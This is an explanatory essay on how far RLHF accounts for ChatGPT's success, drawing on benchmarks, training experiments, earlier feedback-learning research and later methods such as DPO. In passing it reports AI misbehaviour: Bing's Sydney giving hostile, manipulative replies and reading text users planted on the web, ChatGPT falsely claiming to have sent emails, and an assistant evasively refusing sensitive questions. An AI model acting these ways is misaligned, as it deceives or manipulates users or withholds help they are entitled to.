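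Credit can also add up to more than 100% when causes depend on one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ChatGPT had 100 million users as released, but would have had 5 million if OpenAI had offered it only through the API, 30 million if it had run on the original GPT-3, and 60 million if supervised training had replaced RLHF. The losses are 95, 70 and 40 million, or 205 million in all. Attributing "at least half" of the success to RLHF therefore doesn't limit how much the other causes could have contributed. In this example, RLHF's contribution is the 40 million users lost by changing the training method.

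### The base model and the website

Habryka's first claim leaves out the change of base model. He acknowledged that OpenAI had updated GPT-3 before ChatGPT, but guessed that none of the updates was major. Christiano disagreed, and test scores support him. Stanford's HELM project gave many models the same tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-3 scored about 42%, while text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both scored about 57%. FeedME may have contributed to the gain over GPT-3, but it seems unlikely to have added that much knowledge. The switch from FeedME to RLHF between the two later models did not measurably raise the score.

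John Schulman, one of ChatGPT's builders, told Heaven that its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Such benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they could miss much of what RLHF improves.

The base model can't explain the timing, however. Jan Leike told Heaven that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. If a better base model had been enough, developers should have become excited in early 2022. This makes the website look important, though Leike admitted that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had gone viral.

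One participant in the forum exchange went further and argued that a model trained with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much, as long as it had a free and convenient chat interface. Another had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation, including in several small Turing tests, and noticed on the day of ChatGPT's release that it was much better at dialogue. Better prompts might have narrowed the gap, but the anecdote suggests that the interface doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's success.

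### From text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003

Comparing these two models should be a good test of RLHF, because both came from the GPT-3.5 series but only the newer one was trained with RLHF. Scale AI compared them soon after text-davinci-003 came out.

With four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 correctly classified 87.2% of 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral, compared with 91.6% for text-davinci-002. That is a difference of 11 reviews, which could easily be chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 was over 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as accurate as text-davinci-002 had been with examples. RLHF seems to have made the model need less help from the prompt, which matters a great deal to the public but less to developers who already know how to write prompts.

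Scale AI also asked people to judge the models' explanations for 100 classifications. The judges preferred text-davinci-003's explanations about 75% of the time, even though text-davinci-002 had an example to follow. That is a lead of 1.1 points on the Bradley–Terry scale, about the same as InstructGPT's lead over its supervised counterpart. Text-davinci-003 could also write rhyming poems, which text-davinci-002 mostly failed to do.

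Text-davinci-003's summaries of 60 Wikipedia introductions were about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's. Scale AI found the extra text usually helpful, but when it asked for a single sentence, text-davinci-003 wrote 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 wrote 23.

Christiano's word "modest" fits the results for classification with examples better than it fits the other results. But Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for text-davinci-003 and was promoting its own software for comparing models, so it had reasons to find an interesting improvement. OpenAI also warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best datasets available at the time, so even models trained with the same method might have used different data. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better data.

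### What the builders credited

Liam Fedus told Heaven that the conversational data "had a big positive impact on ChatGPT". This explanation overlaps with RLHF, because the conversations supplied both examples to imitate and rankings for the reward model. A supervised model could have learned from the examples but not directly from the rankings.

In his interview with Patel, Schulman said that a model (almost certainly text-davinci-003) would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT with a chat wrapper around it. It was good at writing and poetry, but less accurate than ChatGPT about facts and about its own limits. Both were GPT-3.5 models trained with reinforcement learning, so the conversational data, rather than the algorithm, probably accounts for much of the difference.

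Schulman also described an early problem in which the assistant claimed to have sent an email, or offered to call the user an Uber, when it could do neither. About 30 examples explaining that it lacked these abilities were enough to fix what might have looked like a basic weakness of language models. The model's claims about abilities that the examples didn't cover also became more realistic. Schulman didn't specify how the team used the examples in training.

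When Patel asked whether outsiders could have built ChatGPT by fine-tuning, Schulman partly supported Christiano's position. He thought one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit answers it might never have produced itself. But he thought people could have come "pretty close" by repeatedly editing the model's own outputs and retraining it on the results, though this would have been difficult.

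Reinforcement learning is Schulman's specialty, so he had little reason to understate its importance. But his alternative is harder than collecting a set of good dialogues. It involves training the model on corrected versions of its own answers, so it has one of the main advantages of reinforcement learning.

Patel also mentioned that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo rating about 100 points higher than the original, which corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons. Schulman attributed most of the increase to training after the base model was finished. He listed better data, more data, more rounds of release and collection, and new kinds of annotation, but not a better reinforcement learning algorithm.

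### Experiments that hold the base model fixed

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of training the same model, a comparison that OpenAI's products don't allow. They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 10,000 example answers, trained the resulting model further with each method, and asked people to compare the results with text-davinci-003.

| Method | Wins against text-davinci-003 |
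|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44% |
| Further imitation of the preferred answers | 38% |
| Best-of-n sampling with a reward model | 51% |
| PPO with a reward model | 55% |

PPO scored about 0.4 points higher than supervised fine-tuning on the Bradley–Terry scale. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers, which Dubois and colleagues called binary FeedME, made it worse. But binary FeedME was a crude version of OpenAI's method, because it imitated the better answer in each pair even if both were poor, while OpenAI used only answers with the top rating.

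The PPO model also wrote much longer answers, which probably helped it with the judges. It did slightly better against text-davinci-003 than ChatGPT, which won 53% of its comparisons. Hardly anyone would have chosen a 7-billion-parameter model over ChatGPT for serious work, so preferences on short tasks must have missed much of what made ChatGPT useful.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known evidence for Christiano's side. The researchers fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, people judged LIMA's answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's 65% of the time and GPT-4's 43% of the time. The three systems were built on different base models, so the result doesn't show how much RLHF would have added to LIMA.

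A smaller experiment in the same paper supports what Fedus told Heaven about conversational data. When the researchers added 30 conversations to the training examples, the share of excellent replies in test conversations rose from 45% to 76%. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. If so few conversations helped this much, OpenAI could probably have made a model that converses well without RLHF.

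More recent projects publish results after each stage of training. One example is *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), the training recipe behind the Tülu assistants. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval estimates how often a judge would prefer the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 model, after correcting for length, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

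| Stage completed | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.4% | 76.2% | 93.1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 33.5% | 84.3% | 87.2% |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 34.5% | 87.6% | 85.5% |

Training on comparisons nearly tripled the win rate, even though supervised fine-tuning had already used far more examples than LIMA did. This is evidence against the idea that imitation alone would have done about as well. But the comparison training used direct preference optimization, which isn't RLHF, and another AI model made most of the judgements. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, keeps the same order of stages, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF either.

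*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two algorithms on the same data. PPO outperformed DPO by up to 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general use, while better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%. Together, these experiments suggest that learning from comparisons makes answers substantially better than imitation does, and that most of this gain doesn't depend on PPO. In 2022, though, RLHF was the best-tested way to achieve that gain.

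### Average answers and rare bad ones

Win rates measure typical answers, but a company about to release a chatbot may care more about its worst ones. A participant in the 2023 exchange suggested that RLHF and supervised fine-tuning might differ only modestly in producing good responses, but more in avoiding bad ones.

A small test would easily miss such a difference, so labelers could rate two models as equally good when one fails far more often. Suppose a model gives an outrageous answer to one prompt in 1,000. A test with 250 prompts, the number of reviews Scale AI used, has only about a 22% chance of finding one. ChatGPT had an estimated 13 million visitors a day in January 2023. If each asked one question, this model would produce 13,000 outrageous answers a day, while a model that failed once in 100,000 prompts would produce 130.

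RLHF could plausibly help because reinforcement learning can penalise what a model should avoid, whereas example answers show it only what to do. Huyen attributes this hypothesis to the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg. At β = 0.1, a bad answer that scores 0.3 lower than the alternatives should become about 20 times rarer, falling from 1% of attempts to about one in 2,000. This works only if the reward model gives the bad answer a lower score.

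Some of what the builders said fits this. Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven that ChatGPT had "automatically learned refusal behavior" from training on human preferences. Schulman said the team's biggest concern before launch was ChatGPT making up facts. Limited tests suggested that it was slightly more factual and safer than the models OpenAI already offered, and that small improvement was enough for the team to go ahead. Agarwal added that GPT-3.5 already produced every kind of bad output they found.

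The experiments give less support. InstructGPT made things up about twice as often as the supervised version. Tülu 3's safety score fell after training on comparisons. LIMA, which had only supervised fine-tuning, responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that LIMA was less robust than commercial models and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer. None of these results shows how a version of ChatGPT trained without RLHF would have behaved with millions of people trying to break it.

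### Bing Chat

Microsoft may have run that experiment by accident. In February 2023 it added a chatbot built on OpenAI technology to its Bing search engine. Within days, users reported hostile and manipulative replies from the chatbot, known internally as Sydney. Habryka returned to the exchange and argued that Sydney was what a company gets when it uses the next best method after RLHF, and that the product was "economically unviable".

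The claim that Sydney lacked RLHF began as a guess by an outside commentator, who proposed that Microsoft had been given an early GPT-4 and had fine-tuned it on sample dialogues because it had no time to rebuild OpenAI's RLHF system before a rushed launch. In March, Microsoft confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4. This made the guess more plausible, but Microsoft had confirmed only the base model, not how it was fine-tuned.

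Later statements are inconsistent. Sarah Bird, who led Microsoft's responsible AI engineering team, described fine-tuning the model with OpenAI, simulating hostile conversations and labelling the results automatically. She didn't mention a reward model or reinforcement learning, but "fine-tuning" could include both. On 1 March, Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge of Bing, said that its new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models". Microsoft was using RLHF by March, but this doesn't show whether the February model was trained with it.

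In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. According to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*, the warning was about releasing inadequately trained technology. That would fit a model with too little RLHF or none.

According to a late-2023 magazine account based largely on Microsoft sources, hundreds of workers chose between pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, a method the account called RLHF. It is unclear from the account whether they did this before or after the February launch. Microsoft has also credited RLHF with "step-function improvements" in the responses of generative AI models, but without mentioning Sydney's training. It is reasonable to think the February model had little or no RLHF, but nobody has confirmed it.

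At the time, an essay in Communications of the ACM discussed several other explanations from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, including that Microsoft had turned off a safety filter to learn more from a limited release, or had expected careful prompts to be enough. The essay added that Microsoft might have tried and failed to reuse an existing RLHF model with a newer base model. In that case, Sydney would be evidence that RLHF transfers badly between models.

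Mollman (2023) reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Microsoft blamed very long chats for confusing the model. Parakhin explained that the software lost track of who had said what, so the model continued an argument instead of answering it. He also said that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mainly India and Indonesia, without any such complaint, but Mollman found that a user in India had complained months before the launch. Microsoft had changed the underlying model during that year, so the earlier complaint may have been about a different model.

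Even if Sydney had no RLHF, it differed from ChatGPT in too many other ways for a comparison to show what RLHF contributed. It had a different base model and could search the web, where it found articles and posts about its own strange behaviour that then became part of its prompt. Users who wanted to provoke it could publish text for it to find, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT.

Christiano pointed out that Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with RLHF. He concluded that good supervised training could have produced a much better model than Microsoft's. Schulman's recollections also weaken the case for blaming Sydney's behavior on a lack of RLHF. OpenAI had fine-tuned its first versions of GPT-4 with the methods of its main reinforcement learning project, but he told Patel that they still sometimes gave "pretty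 unhinged outputs".

Habryka offered a bet that if Microsoft relied on more supervised training without RLHF, Sydney would keep failing much more badly than ChatGPT. Microsoft first limited conversations to five turns, then relaxed the limit and introduced new prompts along with its fine-tuned and RLHF models. It never had to withdraw the product, but the changes came too close together for outsiders to tell which had improved Sydney's behavior, so they didn't cleanly test Habryka's prediction either.

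## Would chat products have adopted RLHF anyway?

Even if RLHF made ChatGPT much better, the research at OpenAI deserves little credit for that if somebody else would soon have developed the method. Christiano thinks somebody would have. In the exchange below his January 2023 post, he wrote that RLHF was bound to come sooner or later and that his team had simply done it before it mattered commercially. He expected that ChatGPT's builders would have managed without him. John Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano thought Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. He also thought that if companies had never adopted RLHF, the most likely reason would be that cruder techniques worked just as well.

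Habryka saw no sign that anyone else was about to adopt RLHF. He argued that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other lab focused on making AI more capable had built an RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he discounted because so many of its people came from OpenAI. He put that gap at one and a half years, but it was nearly two and a half, which strengthens his argument. He overlooked DeepMind's Sparrow, but it is a weak counterexample because Geoffrey Irving had moved to DeepMind from OpenAI.

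Habryka didn't accept Schulman as an independent route to RLHF either, because Schulman also cared about safety. Habryka guessed that Schulman would have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman's account supports Habryka's position more than Christiano's, since Schulman followed the safety team into working on human feedback. Even without that team, a reinforcement learning specialist with a capable language model and no formula for a good answer might well have used human judgments as the reward, and by 2018 published papers described how to do it.

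Habryka said RLHF teams with no close link to Christiano would be better evidence on whether chat products would have adopted RLHF anyway. Before ChatGPT, several groups outside OpenAI trained language systems on human feedback, and some came surprisingly close to what ChatGPT became.

### Translation

In July 2017, a month after the paper on games and robots, *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* already described reinforcement learning as the de facto standard for learning from human ratings in tasks such as voice control of robots. The paper used simulated ratings. The obvious next step was to use real ones, and customers of the online marketplace eBay had given 148,000 star ratings to about 69,000 product titles machine-translated from English into Spanish.

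Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, found these ratings too unreliable to improve a translation model. Half the titles had five stars, and the customers' scores showed no correlation with those of bilingual experts. Customers gave one star to the translated title of a listing for bush beans that experts rated 4.66 out of 5. (They may have been rating the beans.)

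Clicks worked better. When a customer searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers could reward translations that used the customer's search words, which improved the model. But they were surprised by how hard it was to beat the much simpler method of fine-tuning the model on translations that had received good feedback. This method is close to FeedME, which came nearly four years later, and the result supports Christiano's view that a cruder technique might have been enough.

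A month later, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) used feedback from university students instead of customers. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from German on a five-point scale, and 14 compared them in pairs. The researchers trained reward models on these judgements, then used reinforcement learning to improve a translation model. This was RLHF in the narrow sense, applied to text 16 months before OpenAI's first paper on RLHF for language.

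The best version gained only 1.1 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while ordinary fine-tuning on human translations could add up to 7. Student ratings were so scarce that about 80% of the reward model's training batches used automatic scores instead. The project also wasn't fully independent of OpenAI, since the researchers followed the 2017 paper in fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the paired comparisons. However, the reward model that worked best used the five-point scores and didn't need that formula, and researchers had been training translation systems on simulated ratings since 2016.

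Two years later, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, explained why working products had not adopted such methods. Letting a system learn directly from its users was too risky, they wrote, citing Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users turned offensive within a day in 2016. Companies also show each user only the output their system ranks highest, so they never learn whether people would have preferred a different one. The ratings they do get are few and noisy.

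The three researchers suggested first training a reward estimator on human feedback, then using it to give the model unlimited feedback, which is the basic design of RLHF. Kreutzer was by then at Google, so a company outside OpenAI's circle employed someone who knew the method and had recommended it in print. Fourteen months later, Google's LaMDA team still used its human ratings only to filter, rank and select text.

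OpenAI avoided most of these obstacles by paying labelers to compare several outputs instead of waiting for customers to rate one. This is simple but costs money, and a company needs some reason to expect the money will be well spent.

### Summaries and conversation

Böhm, Gao and colleagues, who worked mainly at universities in Darmstadt and Israel, published *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first RLHF results on language. They trained a reward model on 2,500 news summaries that crowdworkers had rated for an earlier project, and used it in place of ROUGE, an automatic score that counts phrases shared with a reference summary. On 20 test articles, readers rated the summary from the learned reward higher 75% of the time and the one from ROUGE higher 15% of the time.

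Böhm and colleagues don't cite the 2017 paper, but they cite the Heidelberg study of student ratings, which cites it. In the system behind the 75% figure, reinforcement learning trained only the part that picked sentences from the article, and a separate model reworded them. Research grants paid for the work, and their paper mentions no product.

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) tried to improve open-ended chat. They put more than 40 chatbots online and collected about 14,000 exchanges with the public. They then trained new bots to produce replies users had seemed to enjoy, judging by signs such as a cheerful tone, a longer conversation or the number of times someone typed "ha". OpenAI's first language team credited them as one of its sources for the KL penalty.

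The KL penalty helped. Without it, one bot learned to ask a question every turn and to make every reply as long as the software allowed. But even the bots trained with the penalty earned no better quality ratings than the model they started from.

Jaques and colleagues thought that asking people to press buttons wouldn't scale, citing the 2017 paper as an example, so they relied on indirect signals. Their results seemed to confirm their view. Users could vote on each reply but rarely did, and a bot trained on the votes got lower ratings than one trained on users' apparent mood. Two years after the 2017 paper, well-informed researchers who had read it still considered explicit human judgements impractical. The later experiments with paid labelers probably did more than the 2017 paper to change such opinions.

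### Chatbots with real users

An even earlier system, the University of Montreal's MILABOT, reached the public through a competition in which Amazon let users of its Alexa voice assistant talk to chatbots and score them from 1 to 5. As Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) describe in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, MILABOT contained 22 programs that could each propose a reply, and the team used reinforcement learning to train the software that chose among them. Crowdworkers supplied about 200,000 ratings of candidate replies.

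Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, compared several ways of training a chatbot to choose among candidate replies. The method that scored highest in the first test was trained on simulated conversations, using a model of crowdworkers' ratings as the reward. Users gave it an average of 3.15, compared with 2.86 for a simple hand-written rule. Technically, this was RLHF in a public chatbot in the summer of 2017, and the team did not cite Christiano and colleagues.

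The advantage disappeared in the second test, where a version trained directly on users' scores did better, with 3.06 against 2.92. In the third test, the two were about equal. Two other versions, which used a model of users' scores as the reward, had not beaten the hand-written rule.

Amazon had enough users. Its customers spent over 40,000 hours talking to the competition's chatbots, according to *Conversational AI* (2018), Amazon's own account of the event. The problem was the quality of the candidate replies, because no method of choosing among them can do much if they are poor enough. When one user mentioned having two rabbits, MILABOT's candidates included "bye doggie".

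Other developers collected conversations after releasing a chatbot and trained it to imitate what the humans had typed, which exposed it to trolls. In *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022) review this work and explain why their company, Baidu, hired annotators instead. The annotators held conversations with the help of an 11-billion-parameter model. At each turn the model suggested seven replies, and the annotator could accept one, edit one or write a new one. Baidu treated the final reply as preferred to the suggestions and trained the model on those preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. The finished chatbot scored its candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score.

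Evaluators rated how engaging Baidu's model was in conversations with itself, on a scale from 0 to 2. Imitating the annotators' replies raised the score from 1.24 to 1.60, and adding the preference training raised it to 1.86. This was in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. Like the final version of WebGPT, Baidu's model was trained without reinforcement learning. Baidu's work isn't independent evidence, though, because Lu and colleagues cite WebGPT, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant.

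| Project | Source of feedback | Reward model trained on human judgements | Reinforcement learning of the model that writes the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serban and colleagues, 2017 | crowdworkers and Alexa users | yes | no, only of the choice among replies |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay, 2018 | customers | yes, on unreliable ratings | yes |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, Heidelberg, 2018 | students | yes | yes |
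| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | visitors to a website | no, mainly hand-written measures of their reactions | yes |
| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | crowdworkers | yes | no, only of the choice of sentences |
| Lu and colleagues, 2022 | paid annotators | yes | none |

These projects make it hard to believe that the idea of RLHF for language depended on one paper or one company. It is less certain that chat products would have adopted it anyway. None of the projects from 2017 to 2019 had a base model that could write a good answer to an arbitrary question, and RLHF with a KL penalty mostly reweights answers that the starting model would already give. Better base models would have removed that obstacle regardless of who did the feedback research. But OpenAI also had a team willing to spend years and a labeling budget on the method before any customer wanted it, largely for safety reasons, so a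 purely commercial lab would probably have started later.

### Christiano's estimate

In a footnote he later added to his post, Christiano "wildly guessed" that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020. He thought this might have brought powerful AI a few days closer. The figures agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

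This is an estimate of one person's effect on the whole of AI, and it doesn't separate RLHF from the training of language models. RLHF could have reached chat products a year early with little effect on AI as a whole. Christiano and Habryka also guessed at the effect of releasing ChatGPT, which is a separate question. Christiano thought that skipping the release would have delayed human-level AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka thought the delay would have been closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

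One argument against the value of the early work is that the team could have left RLHF until companies wanted it, and meanwhile worked on something that suited small models. Christiano found this fairly persuasive. He had seen RLHF as a first step towards more ambitious ways of supervising AI, such as debate, and had expected these to start giving interesting results with models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He had underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100.

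Waiting might therefore have done little harm to safety research. The argument is weaker for products because RLHF worked even on the smallest InstructGPT model, so customers could have benefited from it well before debate was practical.

### Putting a number on the delay

"Sooner or later" could mean three months or ten years. One way to be more precise is to list the possible delays, meaning how much later chat products would have adopted RLHF without the research, and give each a probability. The expected delay is the average of the delays weighted by their probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance of a delay of 3 months, a 40% chance of 12 months and a 10% chance of 36 months. Then

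expected delay = 0.5 × 3 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.1 × 36 = 9.9 months.

The least likely case contributes 3.6 of those months, more than a third of the total. If its probability is q and the other two probabilities keep the same ratio to each other, the expected delay is 7 + 29q months.

| Probability of a 36-month delay | Expected delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 months |
| 10% | 9.9 months |
| 20% | 12.8 months |
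| 30% | 15.7 months |

Two people could agree that a three-month delay is the most likely outcome and still disagree by a factor of two about how much credit the research deserves, because one of them thinks a long delay is more probable than the other does. People who argue about what would "probably" have happened tend to overlook this.

The parallel projects are a reason to keep q low, since a three-year delay would mean that nobody built on any of them even after strong base models arrived. But q should stay above zero, because Google had LaMDA and the ratings and still launched no RLHF chatbot before ChatGPT.

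Three months may be too short for the fast case. Meta released Llama 2-Chat less than eight months after ChatGPT, but it could draw on OpenAI's papers, data and example. A company without them would have needed longer, unless it had already started work.

The calculation measures the delay to RLHF, which may differ from the delay to a good chatbot. If there were a 50% chance that a cruder method would have worked just as well from the start, the expected delay to a product as good as ChatGPT would fall to about five months. That chance depends on how much RLHF improved the product, which is still disputed.

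### One paper, one team or a whole field

The length of the delay also depends on which research we assume never happened. If only the 2017 paper were missing, Christiano and Irving could still have started from the Paris group's work on rankings, and might have lost a couple of months. If OpenAI's whole feedback team had never existed, there would have been no summarization paper for Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta to follow, and the best published starting points would have been the studies from Heidelberg and Darmstadt. If nobody had researched learning from human judgements, chat developers would have had to invent the reward model themselves.

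As a made-up example, the delay might be 2 months for the paper, 10 for the team and 40 for the field. Adding these together would count some months more than once, because each longer delay includes the shorter ones.

As with ChatGPT's user numbers, credit can add up to too much even when the contributions don't overlap. Suppose ChatGPT would have come 10 months later without the feedback team and 24 months later without the team behind GPT-3, for a total of 34 months. If neither team had existed, other people could have done both teams' work at the same time, and the product would have come only 24 months late. The total is too high because each separate delay is the full wait for one team's work when the other's is already finished.

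The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides credit into shares that add up to the total. It averages what each team contributes over every order in which the teams could have joined. If the feedback team joins first, it saves nothing, because the product still has to wait 24 months for a base model. If it joins second, it saves 10 months, so its share is 5. The GPT-3 team saves 14 months if it joins first and 24 if it joins second, so its share is 19. The shares total 24 months, but they are only a fair way to divide the credit, and losing the feedback team would still have delayed the product by 10 months.

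Estimating each team's effect separately can also understate their combined effect. Suppose that OpenAI's alignment team and Schulman's team would each have brought RLHF to chat by late 2022 without the other. Losing either team would then have changed nothing, so each would get no credit, even though losing both might have meant a year's delay. Christiano's argument about Schulman has this structure, so he could be right that his own team made little difference even if the two teams together brought RLHF to chat products a year early.

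## How far does the attribution extend to later training methods?

The method OpenAI described for ChatGPT had several parts that developers could replace separately. People compared answers, a reward model learned from their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the policy to score well. Newer methods keep different combinations of these parts, so a product can draw heavily on the RLHF papers without using RLHF in the narrow sense.

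| Method | Who or what judges the answers | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | people | yes | yes |
| Constitutional AI | people for helpfulness, an AI model for harmlessness | yes | yes |
| Direct preference optimization | people or an AI model | no | no |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | a program | no | yes |

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's first RLHF assistant often answered sensitive questions with replies such as "I can't answer that", because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. *Constitutional AI* describes an attempt to fix this without human labels for harm. The researchers also wanted to make the goals of training readable, so they stated them in a short list of principles. People can't work out what a company wants its model to do from tens of thousands of comparisons.

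The researchers started with a model that they had already trained with RLHF to be helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They asked it to criticise each answer according to a principle picked at random from a list of 16, and then rewrite the answer. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app. In its rewrite, it called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on such rewrites, along with ordinary helpful answers.

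Next, another model read pairs of answers from the fine-tuned model and judged which was less harmful. The researchers used its probabilities as labels for the reward model. If it gave answer A a 70% chance of being the better one, the penalty for that comparison was

−0.7 · log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.3 · log σ(r_B − r_A).

The penalty is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) is 0.7, which means a gap of 0.85 between the scores. With a label of 100%, the penalty would keep falling as the gap grew, so training would keep pushing the scores apart. This became a problem when the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, because its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited them to between 40% and 60%, which caps the target gap at about 0.41. Without the limit, the assistant learned to give more extreme answers.

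People still supplied much of the data. The reward model learned from 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, so people made about 43% of the comparisons.

The evidence that Constitutional AI descends from RLHF is very strong. The researchers cite the 2017 paper for RLHF and write that their method "partially replaces" it. Once they have the labels, they say, the rest of the process is "exactly the same as RLHF". They reused the reinforcement learning settings from Anthropic's earlier assistant, and Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both papers. The researchers also point out that RLHF had already moved some way towards AI supervision, since its reward comes from a model and not directly from a person.

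(Their citations are less careful about the name. They list LaMDA among the systems trained with RLHF, although Google didn't use reinforcement learning on it.)

Crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than RLHF models that were equally helpful. This doesn't show that AI judgements are better than human ones, because Anthropic had changed its instructions to crowdworkers. It had collected the human labels for the RLHF models under older instructions that probably favoured dodging the question, but it told the crowdworkers in this comparison to prefer answers that explained an objection over answers that dodged. The new method could also fail through over-training, as older methods could, and over-trained models added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to hostile prompts.

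### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train a policy on comparisons without fitting a reward model first. Their method, DPO, starts from the best possible policy under the KL-penalized objective:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

This formula gives the best policy for a known reward. The researchers turned it around to give the reward for which a known policy is best:

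r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x).

Z(x) is a total over every possible answer to the prompt, so calculating it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. If people preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the usual penalty for the reward model becomes a loss for the policy itself:

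−log σ(β · log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

At the start of training, the policy matches the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the policy then becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the preferred answer and one-twentieth as likely to write the rejected one, the logarithms become about 2 and −3. Multiplying their difference by β = 0.1 gives 0.5. The implied chance that people choose the preferred answer is then 62%, and the loss falls to 0.47.

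Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The update is stronger the more badly the policy misranks the two answers. When the researchers removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. They also proved that the method can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, apart from a shift for each prompt that doesn't change the predicted choices.

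DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons and never samples text from the policy during training. This makes it simpler than PPO and means it needs less compute, but the policy gets no feedback on its latest mistakes and can't learn from prompts that lack comparisons.

In the first experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's Reddit summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue results are weaker evidence because the researchers couldn't get a public PPO model to do better than Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their own, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO. Later experiments on shared data put PPO slightly ahead, so DPO's simplicity is a stronger argument for it than the quality of its answers.

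DPO also descends from the RLHF papers, although its inventors worked at Stanford and none of them co-wrote OpenAI's 2017, 2019 or 2020 papers. Rafailov and colleagues describe the pipeline of Ziegler and colleagues, adopt the objective of earlier RLHF work, and test their method on comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues and from Anthropic. They credit other research for the formula for the policy that best meets that objective. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives DPO from the RLHF objective in the same way. A company that uses only DPO therefore relies on mathematics that came through the RLHF papers, even though it runs no reinforcement learning.

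### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program can mark the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. In the last stage of Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's developers kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with checks of this kind:

average of v(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where v(x, y) is a fixed reward if the answer passes and zero if it fails.

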